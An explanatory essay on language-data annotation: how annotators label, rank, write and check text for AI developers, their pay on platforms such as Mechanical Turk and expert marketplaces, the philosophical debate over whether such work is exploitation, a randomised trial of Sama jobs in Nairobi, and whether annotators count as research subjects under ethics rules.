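# Pay, working conditions and human oversight in language-data annotation

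## What annotators do and how the work reaches them

Language-data annotators label, rate, write or correct text that developers use to train or test language systems. Chatbots, translation programs and hate-speech filters all depend on such data. The researcher or company that sets the annotators' tasks and accepts or rejects the results is called the requester. Much of the literature uses the wider term "data work". In *Ethics of Data Work*, Yang, Strippel and colleagues (2025) use it to cover collecting, sorting, labelling and checking data of any kind. They regard this work as a lasting input to AI, however automated the finished product looks.

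### Four kinds of task

In labelling, an annotator might read the internet comment "Great, another delay" and mark its sentiment as positive, negative or neutral. A program trained on thousands of labelled comments learns to predict the labels of new ones. Annotators can disagree even about a comment this short, because the word "great" suggests a positive sentiment but the sarcasm suggests a negative one. Requesters therefore often give the same comment to several people and settle disagreements by majority vote or discussion.

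In ranking tasks, annotators compare a model's own answers. For example, a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the model writes one short, correct reply and one longer, friendlier reply that gets the number of days wrong. The annotator has to pick the better one. Developers collect many such choices, train a second model to predict them, and then adjust the chatbot towards replies that the second model scores highly. An annotator who doesn't look up the number of days may well pick the friendlier but incorrect reply.

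Sometimes the annotator writes the answer instead. Given the request "Write to my landlord about the broken heating", she drafts the letter a good assistant would write, and the developer trains the model to imitate it. A former content marketer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, did this kind of work in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of Josh Dzieza's report for The Verge and New York Magazine. Several hundred people on her project spent hours on each task, inventing questions that users might ask, writing ideal answers, and then listing in detail what made each answer ideal.

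Annotators who check a model's output look for errors and often correct them. Khaleda Khan, a journalism graduate in Canada, spent six months at xAI correcting the transcripts and answers of its chatbot, Grok. When the model made up facts, she traced how it had reached its answer and corrected it. She described the job as "being an editor of a robot" in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*.

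Not all annotation is used to train models. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the research field behind language systems, and sorted the annotation in them by purpose. Researchers used annotators to build datasets, to judge model output and, less often, to measure how well people do a task so that models can be compared with them. The use of annotators to judge model output grew quickly after 2022.

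### Three routes to the work

On an open crowdwork platform, people register, browse a list of small tasks and take the ones they want. The law usually treats these crowdworkers as independent contractors. Academics use platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch. ADM+S describes data workers on some platforms who have no formal contract at all. The platform classes them as "users", and they often cannot tell which company wants their labels.

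An outsourcing firm employs or contracts annotators and sells their work to AI developers, with its own reviewers, quality analysts and project managers in between. Yang and colleagues describe a typical arrangement in which the client is in a rich country and the annotators are in a poorer one, though American companies also use data workers in the United States.

Expert marketplaces, the newest of the three, recruit graduates and professionals for work that requires training. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as brokers that supply coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to AI developers. According to Fortune (2026), Mercor's hiring process starts with an application and an AI-conducted interview, which Mercor staff then review. Successful applicants grade a model's attempts at small professional tasks, such as drafting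 a legal brief, against a detailed scoring guide. Advertised rates ran from $10 an hour for bilingual work to $150 for finance.

Estimates of the size of these workforces vary with who is counting and what they count. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* of more than five million experts in its network "getting paid" to train models. Fortune reported 30,000 contractors hired in 2025, and Dzieza reports that about 30,000 people work through Mercor in a given week. The five million figure is probably closer to a count of sign-ups than of people with work. According to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that came from developers of foundation models, and Mercor passed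 roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

The routes overlap. A single firm may recruit openly online, manage its annotators closely and sell the finished data under its own name.

### One crowdwork task, from posting to payment

Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), the best-known crowdwork platform for two decades, shows how the small-task arrangement works. The rules described here come from Amazon's *FAQs* for its workers.

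Suppose a researcher wants sentiment labels for 100 comments. She writes instructions, sets a reward of 5 cents per comment, and decides how many people should label each one and how long a worker can hold a task. She can also restrict who sees the task. A typical filter, according to Kunilovskaya and colleagues, admits only workers with a 95% acceptance rate on earlier jobs. The 5 cents is a piece rate, paid for each finished label no matter how long it takes.

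A crowdworker chose a task from a list, and a timer started when they accepted it. If the time ran out, the task went back to the pool. A worker who could not follow the instructions could return the task without affecting their rating, but was not paid for the time already spent on it.

Once a worker submitted an answer, the requester had 30 days to approve or reject it, after which the system approved it automatically. Amazon took no part in the requester's decision. Pay for approved work went into the worker's account, and from there to a US bank account or, for many workers abroad, onto an Amazon gift card. New workers waited at least ten days for their first transfer.

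A requester could reject submitted work, meaning refuse to pay for it, if it was wrong, was incomplete or ignored the instructions. The worker could write to the requester to ask for a review, though Amazon warned that some requesters did not read their messages every day. Submitted answers belonged to the requester, and Amazon's FAQs make no exception for rejected ones.

A worker's effective hourly wage is total pay divided by all the time spent, including time on searching, waiting, training and rejected work. In a hypothetical job that pays 5 cents a comment, a worker who labels 100 comments at 30 seconds each earns $5 in 50 minutes, or $6 an hour. If finding the job and reading the instructions takes another 15 minutes and the requester rejects ten labels, the worker earns $4.50 in 65 minutes, an effective wage of about $4.15 an hour.

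The ten rejections also stay on the worker's record. A beginner with 90 approvals out of 100 now has a 90% approval rate and cannot see any job filtered at 95%. A worker with 1,000 earlier approvals and no earlier rejections would still have a 99% rate. Amazon awarded "Masters" status, which gave workers access to more tasks, using statistical models that included approval rate, length of service and variety of work. Workers could not apply for the status.

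### From research assistants to specialised vendors

Researchers once labelled small datasets themselves or gave the job to students and research assistants. Datasets grew along with models, and academics moved to cheaper, more accessible platforms.

Amazon launched MTurk in 2005, having first built it to help label data for its own store. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside, and Jeff Bezos called the service "artificial artificial intelligence". Amazon's documentation gives a workforce of more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, but researchers in 2018 estimated that only about 2,000 were actively working. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls turning to MTurk in 2015, when illness forced her to work from home, and says it was a full-time job for many others. She later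 became an organiser with Turkopticon, a worker-run advocacy group.

MTurk declined for years before it closed. Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organiser, blamed low investment by Amazon and the arrival of rivals, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Although MTurk sold human judgment, Swiss researchers estimated in 2023 that up to 46% of its workers used AI models to do their tasks. In NLP papers, crowdsourcing's share of annotation tasks fell from 46.7% in 2018–2021 to 25.0% in 2022–2025.

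Amazon stopped taking new MTurk customers on 30 July 2026, announced the platform's closure on 25 August and shut it permanently on 30 September. The only reason it gave was an "assessment" of its services. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject the remaining work.

Machines now do some of the simpler labelling, as in the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues. Twelve people, from professors to master's students, recorded how a sample of papers described 72 annotation tasks, at an estimated €6,300 in staff time, or about €88 a task. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then extracted the same information for 2,667 tasks for €8,300, or about €3 a task. The human answers were still needed to measure the model's accuracy. The model matched the team's final, agreed answers 79.9% of the time and individual annotators' first answers, given before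 any discussion, 74.8% of the time. Two people working separately matched each other 79.2% of the time.

### What developers buy in 2026

Money has moved from simple ratings towards tasks that models still do badly. According to Dzieza's report, this happened because chatbots trained on ratings became good at sounding clever but stayed too unreliable for much real work. Programming was the exception, because a model can learn it by trial and error, with a computer running the code to check whether it works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers now pay professionals to write tests for such work.

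The usual form is a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. For a question about eviction, a lawyer might award points for stating the correct notice period and for naming the relevant statute, and deduct them for citing a case that doesn't exist. A second model can then use the rubric to grade thousands of answers without the lawyer's involvement.

Rubrics are one part of a reinforcement learning environment, a simulated workplace where a model practises, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build, sell or use these environments. Each task has an instruction and a grader. The model tries the task many times, the grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces the successful ones. Comparing the attempts teaches the model nothing if they all fail or all succeed, so several interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least once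 in 64 or 128 tries. An annotator has to find tasks that are hard but not impossible for the model, then write a grader that the model cannot satisfy without doing the task.

The interviewees said coding was still a major source of demand and office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, was growing fast. One thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking. Many of the 18 sell environments and have reason to overstate demand, but spending elsewhere also suggests it is strong. Mercor bought Deeptune, which makes such environments, in 2026, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes the recruitment of doctors, lawyers and engineers to teach and grade models.

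Simpler work continues alongside expert work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Nearly all of them wrote prompts or evaluated outputs, and some flagged violent content or grammatical errors. Expert work may not last any longer for the people who do it. In an extract published by Longreads, Dzieza argues that any particular gig ends once machines can imitate the skill.

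### Supervising people and supervising machines

Requesters supervise annotators by writing the instructions, testing applicants, reviewing the results and deciding whom to keep. This is hard to do well. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it was difficult to find people to oversee the contractors, and wondered how anyone could be sure the contractors weren't using language models.

People also work as overseers of AI systems. This work, called human oversight, means monitoring a system in use with the power to correct or stop it. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* calls data workers the "first line of defense against model failures" and gives the example of workers in India who remotely kept the checkout running at Amazon's automated Go stores. Until MTurk closed, Amazon also sold customers labour through the platform, both for labelling training data and for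 reviewing the output of AI systems in use.

Annotators who evaluate models can also be evaluated themselves. A screenwriter named Fowler, in an account excerpted by Longreads, worked on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. She wrote rubrics for judging a model, then queued on a 24-hour video call for a reviewer to judge her rubrics. Katya got her job through an interview with an AI system, then graded chatbots' conversations. According to ADM+S, data workers may not know whether a person or an AI agent assesses what they submit.

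There are three competing ethical views of what annotators are owed. On the first, annotation is a fair bargain that adults may accept if they understand the terms. On the second, annotators are like research participants, whom the researcher must inform and protect from harm. On the third, they are workers with labour rights, whatever the contract calls them. These views differ on what counts as fair pay, how far a requester may monitor, reject and remove people, what protection annotators need from disturbing material, and who is responsible for working conditions when a developer subcontracts the work. There is also disagreement about whether human oversight saves or adds labour, and about who has the knowledge, time and authority to do it well.

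## The case that paid annotation is a fair bargain

On this view, annotators are adults who take the work when it is better than their alternatives. Horton (2010), in *The Condition of the Turking Class*, defended MTurk when critics were already calling such sites digital sweatshops. He argued that online work gives people in poor countries much of what they would gain by migrating, because they can sell to buyers in rich countries. He cited estimates that moving to the United States would multiply a Bolivian worker's real wages by 2.7 and a Nigerian's by 8.4. An online worker can also stay with her family, spend her earnings at local prices, and avoid "dangerous working conditions, the vagaries of agriculture or tyrannical bosses". The comparison favours crowdwork, since a migrant earns an American wage and a crowdworker may earn a few cents a label.

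Horton also surveyed 200 MTurk workers, randomly assigning each to estimate the percentage of either employers in their home country or MTurk requesters who treat workers honestly and fairly. The 192 usable answers averaged about 64% for employers at home and 69% for requesters, a difference that was not statistically significant. He concluded that "rampant exploitation is a mis-characterization", but cautioned that he was himself a requester and that workers with the worst experiences might already have quit. More than half of the sample was American, so the result is weak evidence about workers in poor countries.

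Flexible hours matter most to people who have few other ways to earn, such as Kauffman when illness kept her at home. Another crowdworker, in a passage from The Nation reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Mechanical Turk*, did not know what other work would let her stay home with her children. Crowdworkers also weighed the terms they were offered. *Being A Turker* (Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues, 2014) studied a forum where they worked out together which requesters and jobs were worth their time.

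### Consent and the best available option

Philosophers developed the argument in a debate about sweatshops, the low-paid factories that supply multinational companies. Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, set it out in steps, which apply to annotation with little change:

1. Most annotators choose the work, even if they have few options.
2. Their choice is strong evidence that they prefer it to those other options.
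3. Taking the work away would therefore probably harm them.
4. The choice is also free enough that taking the work away would violate their autonomy.
5. Other things being equal, it is wrong to harm people or violate their autonomy.
6. So, other things being equal, it is wrong to take the work away.

Critics reply that a poor person has no real choice. Zwolinski accepts that poverty can be coercive, but argues that when it leaves a worker with only a few bad options, removing the best one doesn't help her. He compares her to a man who hands a mugger his wallet to save his life. The man isn't choosing freely, but a passer-by who stopped him from handing it over would make things worse.

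Besides bans, Zwolinski applies this argument to boycotts and costly regulation, because companies may respond to either by moving the work elsewhere. In annotation, they may instead give the work to a language model, which can now do some labelling for a small fraction of the human cost. But his conclusion is only about interference, and he says the six steps do not show that employers treat their workers permissibly. A requester who pays badly might still be doing wrong, even if a government would do more harm by stopping her.

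### If nobody has to hire

Defending the requester requires a further argument. Suppose a university lab could label its comments with a language model, but instead hires a woman in Nairobi at $3 an hour, when her next-best job pays $2. If the lab had used the model, she would have earned $2 and nobody would have accused the lab of exploiting her. It is hard to see how the lab wronged her by offering her a job she prefers.

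This puzzle rests on the non-worseness claim, which the philosopher Alan Wertheimer formulated in 1996. As Wertheimer and Zwolinski (2013) state it, dealing with someone cannot be worse than not dealing with them if you have a right not to deal with them and the deal is consensual, benefits both sides and harms nobody else. Wertheimer doubted the claim, as do most philosophers who write about exploitation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). Zwolinski is more sympathetic to it. He points out that in 1996 workers at a Nike plant in Indonesia earned 5,200 rupiahs a day, while a typical farm worker earned 2,000. Most people did not fault Nike for doing nothing for the poorer farm workers, so he finds it odd to fault the company for helping the factory workers only a little.

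One objection is that the two sides divide the gains unfairly. If an hour of labelling is worth $10 to the lab and the annotator would accept as little as $2, hiring her creates $8 of value to share. At $3 an hour, the lab gets $7 of it and she gets $1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same figures in a similar example, but it also shows why an equal split cannot be the general test of fairness. If a hiker dying of thirst pays $1,000 for a bottle of water, the seller takes advantage of him, even though the hiker gains far more from the sale because his life is worth far more to him than $1,000.

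Wertheimer proposed a different test, which compares the actual price with the one the two sides would reach in a competitive market, with good information and no undue pressure. That price is hard to estimate for annotation, especially if employers have the power to set pay. Still, the test adds a comparison with a fair price, which the non-worseness claim leaves out. Wertheimer and Zwolinski imagine a shop that charges $30 for a snow shovel that normally costs $15. The customer is better off than she would be without a shovel, but worse off than if she had paid the normal price. Likewise, the annotator on $3 is better off than she would be without the job but worse off than on $5, which the lab could afford, so she can reasonably complain about the pay and still want the job.

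Other critics object to profiting from someone's need. Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder argue that we fail to respect people whose basic needs are unmet if we profit from dealing with them but don't make sure those needs are met. Many crowdworkers did depend on the money. In a 2010 survey reported in *Ethics and Tactics*, MTurk was the main source of income for 25% of Indian respondents and 13% of American ones. In another early survey, about 20% said they always or sometimes needed the money to meet basic needs. *Dynamics and Governance of Crowd Work* suggests the true figure was higher, because the survey paid too little to attract people who did crowdwork for tens of hours a week.

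Sample and Snyder's principle is easier to apply to an employer who pays an annotator a monthly salary than to a requester who buys ten labels for 50 cents. The requester can hardly owe the worker a month's rent, just as someone who buys one apple doesn't owe the fruit seller a day's living expenses. But the requester can ask whether a full week's work at the same hourly rate would cover the worker's basic needs.

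The most direct answer to the non-worseness claim is that hiring someone creates new duties. Nobody has to take in a lodger, but a landlord who does must keep the stairs safe, even if the lodger would have taken the room with unsafe stairs. Kates (2023) defends this position for sweatshops, arguing that owners have a right not to hire but owe a non-exploitative wage if they do. Zwolinski worries that a company may find the required wage too expensive and hire nobody, which such rules permit. *The Value of Fairness and the Wrong of Wage Exploitation* (2020) suggests that employers can have a duty both to hire worse-off people and to pay them properly, which would address this worry. In that case, the lab that used a language model instead of hiring annotators might also be at fault.

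Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, separates the employer's duty from what outsiders should do. Employment can be wrongfully exploitative even when the worker agrees and benefits, and outsiders may still have good reason not to interfere. This seems the most defensible position because it keeps the strongest part of the consent argument, the warning against taking away jobs that people want, without treating a worker's acceptance as proof that the pay is fair.

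### Impact sourcing and the Nairobi trial

The case that paid annotation is a fair bargain depends on the work leaving people better off. Impact sourcing means deliberately giving outsourced digital work to people from poor communities, and its supporters claim that annotation jobs can lift workers out of poverty. Economists tested the claim in Nairobi with Sama, an outsourcing firm that later faced litigation and went into liquidation.

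*Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) followed 1,115 applicants to Sama's training programme, which was for low-income people aged 18 to 35 with a high school certificate, good English and little or no formal work experience. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to three groups. The control group received neither training nor a referral to Sama. The second group took a ten-day course in digital skills but got no referral. The third group took the course and could also apply for jobs at Sama's centre, where staff tagged images, classified data and built datasets for clients such as Google and Walmart. The third group was larger because Sama needed staff for a big contract and, for three months, required every new trainee in the study to be placed in that group.

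Interviewers phoned the participants after about 16 months and again after about two and a half years. The table gives the second-round results. For the two trained groups, the figures are the control group's average plus the estimated effect.

| Group | People | Monthly earnings (Kenyan shillings) | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 281 | 13,440 | 30% |
| Training only | 286 | 15,470 (difference from control not significant) | 29% (not significant) |
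| Training and job referral | 548 | 18,410 | 20% |

The referral group earned 37% more than the control group, with gains of 60% for women and 26% for men. Its members also rated their lives about half a point higher on a ten-point scale and were more likely to have savings accounts.

Training alone did much less. On one measure of earnings, the training-only group was significantly behind the control group at 16 months, and only the men later recovered. The researchers think the course raised people's hopes of a technical job without giving them a way to get one. They had also told this group it could apply to Sama after about a year, then extended the study and kept the group ineligible, but they found no sign that waiting for Sama explained the lower earnings.

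Only about half of the referral group ever worked at Sama, so the average gain for those who did was probably larger than 37%. However, 37% of the group still worked there at the last survey, which means much of the gain came from their current Sama wages. Former Sama employees earned more too. Their experience may have helped them elsewhere, or Sama may have hired the strongest candidates.

The pandemic also raised the estimate, because Sama's staff could work from home while the control group's income fell. Among people interviewed before Kenya's restrictions began, the referral group's gain was 3,769 shillings, about 27% of the control group's average of 14,121. The 16-month results are less reliable because the referral group's response rate was 29 percentage points below the control group's.

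Two and a half years may also be too short to tell whether people have escaped poverty. *A Firm of One's Own* (2024) evaluated two programmes for young women in Nairobi, one offering training, equipment and mentoring, and the other a cash grant. Both raised incomes at first, but those gains disappeared over time, even though the programmes' effect on self-employment lasted six years.

The Sama trial is good evidence that a formal annotation job can be better than poor people's other options. It is weaker evidence about crowdwork, because Sama's staff had salaries, health care and pensions. The trial compared people who had a chance of a Sama job with people who did not, so it cannot show whether Sama and its clients kept too much of the gains.

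### Paying by local living costs

Atkin and colleagues put Sama's average pay at $301 a month, including benefits. Over 22 nine-hour shifts, that comes to about $1.50 an hour, far below the legal minimum in the United States but around two and a half times the minimum in Kenya. Supporters of basing pay on local living costs think the Kenyan comparison matters more, because workers spend their wages where they live. If rent, food and transport cost four times as much in Boston as in Nairobi, $4 an hour in Nairobi buys what $16 buys in Boston. Paying $16 in both cities would give the Nairobi annotator four times the Boston annotator's standard of living for the same work, and would remove one of the main reasons to hire in Nairobi.

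The idea that a fair price depends on the place is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites John Locke, who thought a merchant could justly charge more for corn in a town close to famine than in one with normal supplies, because the just price was the market price where he sold. But Locke thought it unjust to charge a captain in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sold for 100. By the same reasoning, a requester may pay the going rate in Nairobi but may not offer less than that to someone she knows is desperate.

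Locke's rule is awkward for online work, though. An annotator in Nairobi and one in Boston may be selling to the same buyer, and a correct label is worth the same to that buyer wherever it comes from. Local wages can also fall below local living costs, because people in a city with high unemployment may accept pay that doesn't cover their rent. The argument from living costs therefore supports wages that buy a similar standard of living in each place, rather than whatever people in a poor city will accept. It doesn't settle which country's minimum wage should apply.

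### Workers who are misinformed or cannot easily leave

The fair-bargain view depends on workers knowing what they are agreeing to. Wertheimer and Zwolinski describe a car seller who winds the odometer back from 90,000 miles to 50,000. The buyer's consent is not valid, because the seller has misinformed him about the car. A requester who knowingly advertises a thirty-minute task as a ten-minute one misleads the annotator in a similar way, since the real hourly pay is a third of what she expected. The purpose of the work may also matter to her, and she cannot judge it if she doesn't know who the client is.

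Zwolinski answers that stronger disclosure rules or public information campaigns can remedy workers' ignorance. He prefers these to a ban, which would also take the job away from people who understood the terms. But he admits that some dangers are hard to appreciate before starting a job, and disturbing material may be one of them. Disclosure also costs money. Horton warned that if Amazon had to check that no task was being used to generate spam, the checks might cost more than the profit on each task. Even so, anyone who defends annotation because workers consent to it must want them to know how long a task really takes, what it contains and when a requester can refuse to pay.

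The argument also weakens when workers cannot easily leave. Zwolinski accepts that it fails for forced labour, and that it does not succeed as stated if employers close off workers' other options. He cites a 2000 government report from El Salvador that found no union with a collective contract in 229 export factories employing about 85,000 workers. Employers had responded to organising attempts with mass firings and blacklisting.

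Annotators can be tied to a job by less drastic means. A crowdworker with a long record of approved work would usually have to build up a new one on another platform. If pay on her current platform falls, she may stay because starting again would leave her worse off. Her staying shows that she prefers the lower pay to starting again, but it doesn't show that she would have signed up on those terms.

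## The case for protecting annotators as research participants

Fair pay does not protect annotators from disturbing text or from requesters who publish details that identify them. Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Fair Pay* that NLP researchers had come to see a decent wage as their only duty to crowdworkers. One university course taught students that "paid labeling does not require IRB approval", meaning approval from an institutional review board, the university committee that checks research on people before it begins.

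A search of the 6,776 papers accepted by three leading NLP conferences between 2015 and 2020 found 703 that used crowdworkers. Of those, 122 (17%) discussed payment and only 14 (2%) mentioned a review board's approval or exemption. Some researchers may have gone to a board without mentioning it, so the number who sought review may be higher.

Shmueli and colleagues name five harms that can occur even when the pay is good. Violent or hateful text can distress the people who label it. Annotators' answers, and the time they take to give them, can reveal their politics, mood or background. Requesters may recruit vulnerable people without knowing it, since they can rarely confirm a crowdworker's age or circumstances. Crowdworkers can lose their anonymity, and game-like tasks may encourage addictive behaviour.

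The evidence for these harms is uneven, and loss of anonymity is the most concrete of them. MTurk identified each worker by a fixed 14-character code that Amazon also used on its other sites, so a web search for the code could lead to the worker's product reviews and from there to her name. At least one research team printed the codes in a figure. The only support cited for addiction is an argument that the rewards in a game-like task could be addictive, with no cases among annotators.

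### When an annotator counts as a human subject

American rules on research with people grew out of abuses such as the Tuskegee study. From 1932 to 1972, researchers left 399 Black men with syphilis untreated to watch the disease progress, after recruiting them with a false promise of free healthcare. The scandal led to the Belmont Report, which set out three ethical principles for research, and to the 1991 federal policy known as the Common Rule. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2018), government departments published a "final rule" revising that policy in January 2017. Shmueli and colleagues call the revision the Final Rule, while others still call it the Common Rule. The rule binds institutions that take federal money or agree to follow it, and nearly all American universities apply it to all their research on people.

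The rule protects annotators only if the project is research and they are human subjects. Research means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A university team that labels comments for a published dataset meets this definition, but a company that labels them to improve its chatbot usually does not. Most annotators at outsourcing firms and expert marketplaces therefore fall outside the rule. *Ethics Whitepaper* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) advises organisations to set up their own review boards where necessary, but a company not bound by the rule can ignore this advice.

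The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual "about whom" a researcher obtains information. The researcher must either interact with the person and use, study or analyse the resulting information, or obtain, use or generate private information that identifies the person. Posting a task and collecting the answers is a form of interaction, so in most annotation projects the difficult question is whether the information collected is about the annotators.

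A crowdworker who decides whether a tweet is hateful may reveal her politics, whereas one who marks the nouns in a sentence gives information only about the sentence. The University of Washington advises its researchers that asking people what they think about something usually yields information about them, while asking for facts unrelated to them does not. By that test, an annotator who gives her opinion on whether a chatbot's reply is friendly or rude may be a research subject. An annotator who writes a story or makes up questions is likely to reveal still more about her interests and background. Shmueli and colleagues judge the risk of exposing sensitive information to be low for factual labelling, medium for subjective labelling and evaluation, and high for writing text.

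Whether annotators count as research participants also depends on the study's purpose. A researcher who compares how men and women label the same tweets is certainly studying the annotators, while one who collects hate-speech labels to train a filter may not be.

Shmueli and colleagues also think that many studies that look harmless need an initial ethics review because the researcher obtains identifying information. They include even a noun-labelling task on MTurk, which gave requesters each worker's code, because that code was linked to the worker's name, email address and bank account.

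That review is often light. A board can exempt low-risk studies from full review, though researchers cannot exempt themselves. One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with consenting adults if nobody can trace the answers to them or if disclosure would not put them at risk. Guidance from Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College adds that a benign intervention must be unlikely to offend or embarrass the subjects. Labelling nouns would easily meet that condition, but a task that involves reading hundreds of slurs might not.

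### The Belmont principles in a toxicity-labelling task

*The Belmont Report*, by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, sets out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. It lists three applications of them: informed consent, the assessment of risks and benefits, and the selection of subjects.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical project in which a team wants annotators to rate 20,000 English-language tweets on a four-point scale of toxicity. The team recruits people who have experienced online harassment because it wants the labels to reflect the views of those most affected by abuse.

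**Respect for persons** means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who are less able to do so. Before annotators start, the team warns them that the tweets may contain slurs and could bring back past trauma. It also tells them that it will ask for demographic details and explains how it will store them. Since the team uses some clearly toxic tweets to screen applicants, the warning has to come before the screening. Consent should also include the freedom to stop. An annotator who wants to stop after 40 tweets doesn't have that freedom if she loses the pay for them, as could happen on MTurk when a worker returned an unfinished task.

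**Beneficence** means weighing the benefits of research against its risks and reducing those risks where possible. The benefit here is better research on content moderation, and the main risk is distress. Team members each label 50 tweets to test the instructions, which would also give them some idea of how unpleasant the work is. They could also limit how many tweets each person reads, or check whether a smaller dataset would answer the same questions.

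**Justice** concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. This is the hardest principle to satisfy here, because the team's recruitment rule exposes people who have already suffered abuse to more of it. The annotator pool therefore has a higher proportion of women and people of colour than the platform as a whole. In the team's defence, these groups stand to gain from better moderation, and excluding them would leave other people to decide what counts as abuse. That defence is weaker if the annotators live where the resulting filters will never be used, and it would fail if the team had chosen them because their labour was cheap.

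### Are annotators workers instead?

Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argue that many annotators are not human subjects. They distinguish information *about* a worker from information that only comes *from* her. In one of Kaushik's experiments, crowdworkers wrote questions for 15 cents each, and a second group could earn another 15 cents for every question that fooled a model. Those crowdworkers were subjects because the researchers compared the groups to learn how the set-up affected people's work. A person who labels parts of speech to train a model is not a subject, because nobody is studying her.

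They support this by comparing crowdworkers with researchers, who often label data themselves. A professor who labels 500 tweets is not experimenting on herself, so a crowdworker who labels the same tweets is not a subject either, because both are helping to build the materials for the research. If everyone who supplied information for a study were a subject, every lab assistant would be one, which the authors consider absurd.

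Universities disagree about what counts as human-subjects research. Whittier College says that interviews about things or policies, such as cafeteria menus, may not count. Loyola University counts any project that publishes data gathered by interviewing, surveying or observing people. The same annotation project might therefore need a review at Loyola but not at Whittier.

Shmueli and colleagues call it a grey area whether all crowdwork is human-subjects research, and they warn that treating every crowdworker as a subject could put university researchers at a disadvantage to companies. Kaushik and colleagues wrongly attribute to them the view that all crowdwork is such research. The two groups differ more over what should protect annotators who are not subjects. Kaushik and colleagues want employment and workplace safety rules to protect these annotators, rather than a wider definition of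 a human subject.

Pay is a strong reason to agree with them, because ethics boards are not set up to regulate wages. The conditions for the benign-intervention exemption concern consent, identification and harm from disclosure, not hourly earnings. Shmueli and colleagues quote University of Virginia guidance that payment should not become an "undue inducement", a sum that tempts people to take risks they would otherwise refuse. A board might therefore approve a harmless task at $1 an hour but object to a generous rate for reading violent posts. Yang and colleagues recommend extra pay for disturbing work, as an employer might offer for a dangerous job.

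Shmueli and colleagues reply that research ethics still covers people who are paid, since researchers routinely compensate subjects for their time. They also want researchers to apply the Belmont principles, which they think require fair pay, whether or not the law requires a review. Labour law also has gaps. Díaz and colleagues note that the US minimum wage does not apply to crowdworkers, because they are independent contractors. Even if it did, it would not entitle an annotator to know what her labels are for or to withdraw them later.

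The comparison with the professor also leaves out how her position differs from the crowdworker's. She knows what is in the file and why she is labelling it, and she can stop without losing money or damaging her rating. Kaushik and colleagues accept that two people can do the same work and be owed different things under their contracts. They argue about whether the activity is work or research, which leaves open how much protection the crowdworker needs.

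Kaushik and colleagues point out that some annotators also go unprotected because of how researchers divide a project. Suppose one team pays crowdworkers to write questions and releases the questions with anonymous worker numbers. A second team then uses the dataset to study how the crowdworkers write. The first team studied only the questions, and the second never dealt with the crowdworkers or saw their identities, so it is possible that neither team needs an ethics review. A single team that did both jobs would need one. Something close to the two-team case happened in 2019, when Geva and colleagues analysed several public datasets and trained models to predict which crowdworker had written a given text.

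Kaushik and colleagues propose closing this loophole by adding the word "releases" to the rule, so that a team planning to publish such a dataset would need approval before collecting it. A team could still split one project into two applications without releasing anything, so Kaushik and colleagues also want boards to consider related studies together. That is difficult in NLP, where researchers often think of new questions after they have the data.

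Yang and colleagues take a third position, that annotators are research collaborators. They want researchers to offer annotators authorship or other credit, and to remain responsible for their treatment even when a platform or outsourcing firm handles the hiring. Because credit can conflict with anonymity, researchers would have to ask each annotator whether she wants to be named.

Kaushik and colleagues probably have the better reading of the law, since a noun label does not seem to be information about the person who supplied it. But the ethical case for warning annotators, protecting their identities and letting them stop does not depend on that reading. An annotator reading violent posts needs the same warning whether she is a research subject, a worker or a collaborator.

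### What authors have to disclose

Conferences can ask about the treatment of annotators even when no board has reviewed the work. In December 2021, the peer-review service of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist, which was "intended to inform and educate", according to ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021). Authors complete it when they submit a paper. In the current version, published by ACL Rolling Review, those who used annotators or human participants must answer whether they reported:

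- the full instructions, including any warnings about risks;
- how they recruited and paid people, and whether the pay was adequate for where those people live;
- whether and how they obtained consent, for example by explaining how they would use the data;
- whether an ethics board approved the study or found it exempt;
- basic demographic and geographic information about the annotators.

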